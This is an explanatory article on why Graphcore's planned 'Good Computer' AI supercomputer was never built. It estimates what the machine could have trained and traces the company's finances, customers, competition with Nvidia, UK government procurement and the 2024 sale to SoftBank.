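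If a model of 500 trillion parameters used 1 per cent of them, or 5 trillion, for each token, training it on 300 billion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations, or about ten days at full speed. Reading and writing memory would add less than a day. With batches of 3.2 million tokens, as for GPT-3, the run would have about 94,000 steps. At the advertised bandwidth, reading all 4 petabytes of memory and writing them back would take 0.8 seconds per step.

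So the machine could have completed the training run, but the resulting model would not necessarily have been good. If the router spread the data evenly among the experts, each would train on only about 1 per cent of it, or 3 billion tokens. More data would lengthen the run. At 20 tokens for each of the 5 trillion parameters in use, training would take nine and a half years, and at 20 for each of the full 500 trillion it would take about 950. Nobody had shown which parameter count, if either, was the right basis for deciding how much data a model this large and sparse needed.

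Conditional sparsity also makes Patel's concern more serious. The experts would be spread over thousands of chips, and the ten-day figure leaves out the time needed to send each token's data to the chips holding its chosen experts and return the results.

Researchers in China had already tried something similar. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 288*, described BaGuaLu, a system that a team from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and other institutions ran on a new Sunway supercomputer. The team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1.93 trillion parameters and checked that their software could handle versions with 14.5 trillion and 174 trillion. This is good evidence that a large enough machine can hold and update a sparse model of roughly the size Graphcore had in mind. But the team did not fully train the largest version, so their work is not evidence that such a model would learn anything a smaller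 one could not.

Graphcore had much less to show. Barlow's example of its work on large models was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-J that the company had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task). He promised announcements in the coming months about training models of GPT-3's size on IPUs, and said Graphcore was still developing its approach to large mixture-of-experts models.

### Model sizes since 2022

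No developer has disclosed a model near 500 trillion parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with about 1 trillion, and kept that size for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 with nearly 2 trillion. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that his company xAI had based Grok 4 on a model of 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, which is little more than 1 per cent of the Good Computer's target. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so larger ones may exist, but there is no sign that any has hundreds of trillions of parameters. The quadrillion-parameter model that Future Timeline predicted did not arrive by the middle of the decade.

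Graphcore was right that developers would adopt conditional sparsity. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its parameters, or 3 per cent, for each token. But Moonshot used the computation this saved to train the model on more data, 15.5 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as GPT-3 had. By the same formula, the Good Computer could have done that training in three and a half days at full speed, using less than half a per cent of its memory.

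## Why the machine was never built, 2022 to 2026

Graphcore apparently never announced that it had cancelled or postponed the Good Computer, and it never named a buyer. By the end of 2024, neither the machine nor the new chip it required had appeared, and SoftBank owned the company. Nobody at Graphcore appears to have explained publicly what went wrong, so any explanation is an inference from the company's finances, customers and staffing in those years.

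### The last references to the machine

Graphcore kept promoting the plan for some months after the launch. In June 2022, Knowles gave a conference talk on how to reach human-scale or even superhuman AI with "current or near-future technology". The company's summary of the talk, Knowles (2022), *Computers for Superhuman Cognition*, directed readers to the Good Computer announcement. Graphcore's last known use of the name was in Barlow's blog post that October.

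In November 2023, at least a year after Graphcore stopped using the name "Good Computer", its business development director, Soubrane, showed a workshop of astronomers a slide stating that the company "is developing an Ultra-Intelligence Machine". The slide gave no date, price or speed for the machine. It repeated a phrase from the 2022 announcement, so Soubrane may have reused old material. Graphcore had evidently not disowned the plan, but the slide is poor evidence that engineers were still working on it.

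The only later report on its progress is Harold's *SoftBank buys Graphcore*, written for the market research firm Jon Peddie Research. Citing unnamed sources, he wrote in July 2024 that the company's next generation, "named the Good computer", was "far from ready". He seems to have meant the next chip as much as the supercomputer. Graphcore's product range supports his report, since AnandTech's *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer* lists the Colossus MK2, the 2020 design on which Bow was based, as the company's best processor at the time of the sale.

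### Microsoft, Oslo and the investors

Microsoft was an investor in Graphcore and, in 2018, the first customer for its chips. Sources disagree about when it stopped using them. BusinessCloud reports that Microsoft stopped using them in its cloud computing centres in 2020. UKTN's *Graphcore loses Microsoft deal as key investors write down stake value*, relaying an October 2022 report in The Times, describes a supply deal announced in 2019 and "since" scrapped, but gives no end date. A later UKTN article puts the loss in 2022, which may only be the year the press found out.

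The earlier date fits Graphcore's revenue better. The company took in about $5 million in 2021, which is very little if a large cloud provider was a regular customer. Sifted's *Graphcore investor cuts stake valuation by 45%* (2024) gives the reported value of the Microsoft deal as $1 billion. If Microsoft had stopped by 2020, Graphcore announced the Good Computer after losing the customer most able to afford one.

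Graphcore laid off staff in September 2022 and closed its Oslo office a month later, according to Sifted. Barlow's post promoting the Good Computer appeared that same month. Some of the Oslo engineers then joined Meta to work on supercomputing systems for its data centres, Analytics India Magazine reports. Reuters had described them in May 2023 as a team that worked on networking chips for AI. Nobody has said publicly whether they had worked on the Good Computer, but the machine would have needed engineers with their expertise to link its thousands of chips.

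Investors were also losing confidence. Baillie Gifford, a Scottish fund manager, cut the value of its $16.6 million holding to $11.9 million during 2022. Sequoia wrote its stake down to zero in 2023, according to a Sunday Times report that Bloomberg repeated. Molten Ventures, a listed British fund, had put in £24 million over several years. It valued its stake at £113.5 million in 2022, £37.2 million in 2023 and £20.6 million in March 2024. That fall of more than 80 per cent in two years would have made it very hard for Graphcore to raise money on good terms. Chip companies need a lot of money because they have to pay for the design, the software and the first production run before they have anything to sell.

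### The 2022 accounts

Graphcore's accounts for 2022, filed in October 2023, showed that revenue had fallen 46 per cent to $2.7 million and the pre-tax loss had grown 11 per cent to $204.6 million. Bloomberg Law's *UK's Nvidia Rival, Graphcore, Needs Funds After Loss Widens* (2023) reports that the company ended the year with $157 million in cash and short-term investments. In 2019 Toon had predicted revenue of $1 billion by 2024, according to the newsletter Turing Post.

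At the advertised price of $120 million, one Good Computer would have brought in 44 times Graphcore's total sales in 2022. A single firm order, partly paid in advance, could have transformed the company's position. Without one, Graphcore had to finance the new processor, stacked logic and faster memory itself, and then hope to find buyers.

At the 2022 rate of pre-tax loss, the $157 million in cash that Graphcore held at the end of that year would have lasted about nine months. In practice it could last somewhat longer, because a pre-tax loss can include costs that use no cash, and because Graphcore was cutting its spending. The trade publication DCD reports that the workforce fell by 21 per cent to 494, and that the company needed new funds by May 2024 to be sure of staying in business. That deadline was a little under 17 months after the end of 2022, which suggests that Graphcore expected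 to use about $9 million a month.

Lack of money is therefore the most direct and best-documented explanation for why the machine was never built, but it does not explain why the money ran short. Graphcore had raised roughly $700 million in all, enough to bring two generations of processor and Bow to market, but few customers had bought them.

Graphcore blamed the economy. UKTN's *Bristol chip firm Graphcore seeks new investment as losses widen* quotes the company on "softer demand for hardware sales" and reports that it depended on a small number of customers. The downturn hurt many technology companies in 2022 and probably made investors more cautious. But Nvidia's sales to data centres rose by about 41 per cent in its financial year to January 2023, so demand for AI hardware was not soft everywhere. Graphcore also continued to struggle during the generative AI boom that followed.

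### Customers and Nvidia's software

An unnamed investor told The Times in 2022 that people wanted Nvidia's technology "because it's the safe bet". Most AI developers already wrote their programs for Nvidia's chips, using its CUDA software and the many tools built on it. To use an IPU, they had to convert their models and learn to debug unfamiliar software, with fewer people to ask for help. An AI researcher who had worked closely with Graphcore told Turing Post that the IPU was better than Nvidia's hardware in some cases, but that developing software for Nvidia was much easier. Former employees blamed the collapse of the Microsoft deal on software that was hard to use and maintain, according to a Sifted report cited by Turing Post.

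Knowles had chosen to make a different kind of chip from Nvidia's. "The world doesn't need another Nvidia; Nvidia are quite good," he told DCD in 2023. This was a reasonable strategy for a small company, which had little chance of making a better graphics chip than Nvidia. But it also meant that new customers had to do extra work before seeing any benefit.

The argument applies less clearly to the Good Computer than to Graphcore's smaller systems. An organisation spending $120 million on one machine could afford a team of programmers to adapt its models. But it would also risk far more money than a buyer of a smaller system on a supplier that might not survive to maintain the software. The Good Computer was to run the same Poplar software as earlier IPUs, so it would not have solved the problem.

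Resellers also had reasons to be cautious. According to ServeTheHome's *Graphcore Gobbled Up By SoftBank Owner of UK Chip Companies*, Dell had backed Graphcore and was very late to the market for Nvidia AI servers. The article predicted that other server makers would not want to annoy Nvidia by selling new IPU systems.

Nvidia's hardware had meanwhile caught up with the plan. Nvidia announced its Hopper generation less than three weeks after Graphcore announced the Good Computer. Soubrane's slides listed Hopper at 2,000 teraflops in 8-bit arithmetic and about 1,000 in 16-bit, nearly three times as fast as Bow. Each chip in the Good Computer was to provide about 1,200 teraflops. If that was a 16-bit figure, Graphcore's chip would have arrived in 2024 only a fifth faster than one Nvidia was already selling in large numbers. If it was an 8-bit figure, Graphcore's chip would have been slower.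 The Good Computer would still have had an advantage in memory, and in price if Graphcore could have kept to $120 million.

Harold also lists low manufacturing yield (the share of chips that work) as a problem, but he gives no figures. If he is right, the stacked-logic chip would have been a particularly risky next step, because bonding whole wafers tends to lower yield further.

### From selling computers to renting them

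Graphcore responded to weak sales by renting out its chips. Knowles told DCD that the company had decided to run "an AI cloud" instead of selling hardware. Customers could try an IPU for a few hours without buying a system, which lowered the risk of choosing an unfamiliar chip. Graphcore told its shareholders it expected cloud services to overtake hardware sales within a few years.

This made the Good Computer harder to finance. Under the original plan, the customer would pay $120 million and own the machine, whereas a cloud company has to build the machine first and earn the money back in rent. Even at two thirds of the advertised price, building one would have used half the cash Graphcore held at the end of 2022, on top of the cost of developing the chip. Harold describes the cloud business as very slow to win customers. The change of model was probably more a result of Graphcore's difficulties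 than a cause of them.

According to Soubrane's slides, data centres worldwide held 6,000 Graphcore IPUs by late 2023, fewer than the 8,192 planned for a single Good Computer.

### The British government's choice

In March 2023 the British government committed £900 million to a very fast public supercomputer and to computing for AI research. Two weeks later Toon wrote to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, asking the government to direct a large percentage of the spending on computers to British companies (Toon (2023), *Open letter to the UK Prime Minister on investment in Exascale compute*). He warned that "digital giants like US-based chipmaker Nvidia" would otherwise quickly consume the money. He accused Nvidia of supplying researchers with cheap chips to shape their habits, and pointed out that American national laboratories had bought IPUs to keep their options open.

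Toon's argument was reasonable, although he had an obvious interest in the outcome. A government that buys only the dominant product makes it harder for anyone to develop an alternative. But researchers need a machine that runs their existing programs, and a public body takes a serious risk if it depends on a supplier that is running out of money. Ministers did not know the 2022 figures when the letter arrived, but the press had already reported the layoffs and the lost Microsoft business.

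The letter does not mention the Good Computer. Toon offered to reserve up to 3,000 existing IPUs in a data centre in South Wales, "installed and ready to go". They would have provided about 1 exaflop if they were all Bow chips and 0.75 if they were all the older kind. That is at most about a tenth of the Good Computer's planned speed. The offer suggests that many of Graphcore's chips had no customer. If the worldwide total was already near 6,000, Toon was offering the government up to about half of them.

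DCD reported that the UK government planned to use sovereign hardware, and that Graphcore was the country's only large designer of AI chips. But Isambard-AI, the large AI machine that the government did pay for, uses Nvidia chips. It opened in Bristol, Graphcore's home city, on 17 July 2025 and cost £225 million (about $300 million), according to the University of Bristol's *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with the university and Nvidia. TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer* reports another £75 million for running costs over five years.

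The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* gives Isambard-AI's speed as over 21 exaflops for AI and about 200 petaflops for traditional scientific work. The AI figure is probably not comparable with the Good Computer's, which is about half as large. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each containing a Hopper processor. At 2,000 teraflops each, they would reach about 11 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. The university's figure is about double that, presumably because it uses Nvidia's higher rating for networks in which half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, Isambard-AI should peak at about 5.4 exaflops.

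If Graphcore's 10 exaflops were 16-bit operations, the Good Computer would have been nearly twice as fast as Isambard-AI. Its promised price of $120 million was also well under half of what Isambard-AI cost, though that comparison is a little unfair because Isambard-AI's cost covers the whole facility. The Good Computer would have had more than three times the memory, since Isambard-AI has about 864 gigabytes in each of its 1,362 nodes, or 1.2 petabytes in all.

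The government could not have bought that machine, because Graphcore had only Bow to sell when the University of Bristol finalised Isambard-AI's design and procured the first part of it in early 2024. Matching Isambard-AI's 16-bit speed would have taken about 15,600 Bow chips, 15 times as many as in the largest system Graphcore offered. They would have cost around $145 million at list price, which is plausible, but nobody had shown that so many would work well together.

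Turing Post writes that the government did not support Graphcore's Good Computer project, which implies that Graphcore asked for support, but there is no public sign that it did. A large government order for Bow chips might have kept the company independent for longer and paid for some of the work on the next generation. The lack of such an order therefore plausibly contributed to the machine never being built, though only at a late stage. By March 2023 Graphcore had already lost much of its revenue and its Oslo team, and it had at most 21 months left to deliver.

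### Withdrawal from China

Graphcore lost another market, China, in November 2023 because new American export rules restricted the sale of advanced AI chips there. A company spokesman told the South China Morning Post that Graphcore could no longer sell IPU systems in the country (*British AI chip darling Graphcore pulls out of China*). The company laid off most of its Chinese staff, according to a Bloomberg story carried by AJOT.

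Toon had said a month earlier that China accounted for "maybe 20 to 25%" of the business. On 2022 revenue, that would be less than $700,000 a year, far too little to determine whether a $120 million machine was built. The loss of future sales was more serious. Toon had thought earlier restrictions on Nvidia gave Graphcore an opportunity in China, and the new rules removed it while he was looking for investors.

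### The sale to SoftBank

SoftBank announced on 11 July 2024 that it had bought all of Graphcore. The companies did not disclose the price. An investor told Harold that it was "around £400 million" ($517 million), and other press reports gave figures from $500 million to just above $600 million. Any of these prices would be less than Graphcore had raised, and around a fifth of its $2.8 billion valuation in 2020.

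Some shareholders published what they received. Alliance News reports that Chrysalis Investments expected about $56 million and that Molten realised $26 million. Molten's proceeds were worth about £20 million, around a sixth less than the £24 million it had invested. Harold reports that former employees lost all their share options, while at least three senior executives were to receive cash and stay with the company.

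SoftBank was involved with Graphcore before it bought the company. Graphcore's founder dates their "close partnership" to 2023 in *Nigel Toon steps down at Graphcore* (Toon, 2026). Harold writes that many of the meetings before the sale were with Arm, the British chip designer that SoftBank controls, and that Graphcore had spent several months adopting Arm's design methods. The next chip may therefore have been moving away from the 2022 plan before SoftBank took over.

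### Graphcore since the sale

Knowles, who had presented the Good Computer to the press, left in August 2025, as Sifted's *Graphcore cofounder exits company one year on from SoftBank acquisition* (2025) reports. Toon left on 31 July 2026. In his farewell, he said the company had nearly 1,000 employees, about twice as many as at the end of 2022, and new development centres in Austin, Texas, and Bengaluru, India. He recalled the first IPU at some length but did not mention the Good Computer.

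The growth depends on SoftBank's money. On 10 April 2026 Graphcore issued a single share for $457 million, and a spokesperson confirmed to CNBC that the investment came from SoftBank. Digital Today, citing CNBC, reported that Graphcore expected more funding during the year. The payment is nearly four times the advertised price of a Good Computer and almost three times the cash Graphcore had at the end of 2022. The Bengaluru campus opened in May 2026. Peddie, in *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank*, says SoftBank committed £1 billion to it, with 500 engineering jobs.

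It is less clear what all these people are designing. Peddie writes that Graphcore and Ampere, another chip company in the SoftBank group, are developing a chip called Izanagi, which would combine the IPU with Ampere's processors and go into SoftBank's Stargate data centres in 2026. He gives no source, and his technical details need confirmation because he also puts Bow's internal memory at 47.5 megabytes, when it has about 900. In 2024, AnandTech described Izanagi as SoftBank's own project and left open what part Graphcore would play. There is no sign that Graphcore has put a successor to Bow on sale.

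No product is known to use anything developed specifically for the Good Computer. Graphcore has not released a chip with computing circuits on two bonded wafers, or a machine with close to 4 petabytes of memory. Whatever Graphcore is designing for SoftBank may use some of this work and the basic IPU design, but the company has not said so.

Fractile, another company with an office in Bristol, is now trying to bring large amounts of memory closer to the processor, though it has no known connection with Graphcore's plan. It plans to place custom memory chips directly above the computing circuits, according to *Europe's AI chip moment* (Harold, 2026). It raised $720 million in November 2026 at a valuation of about $7 billion. This time the British government is among the investors, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Fractile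 expects to deliver its first chips in 2027.
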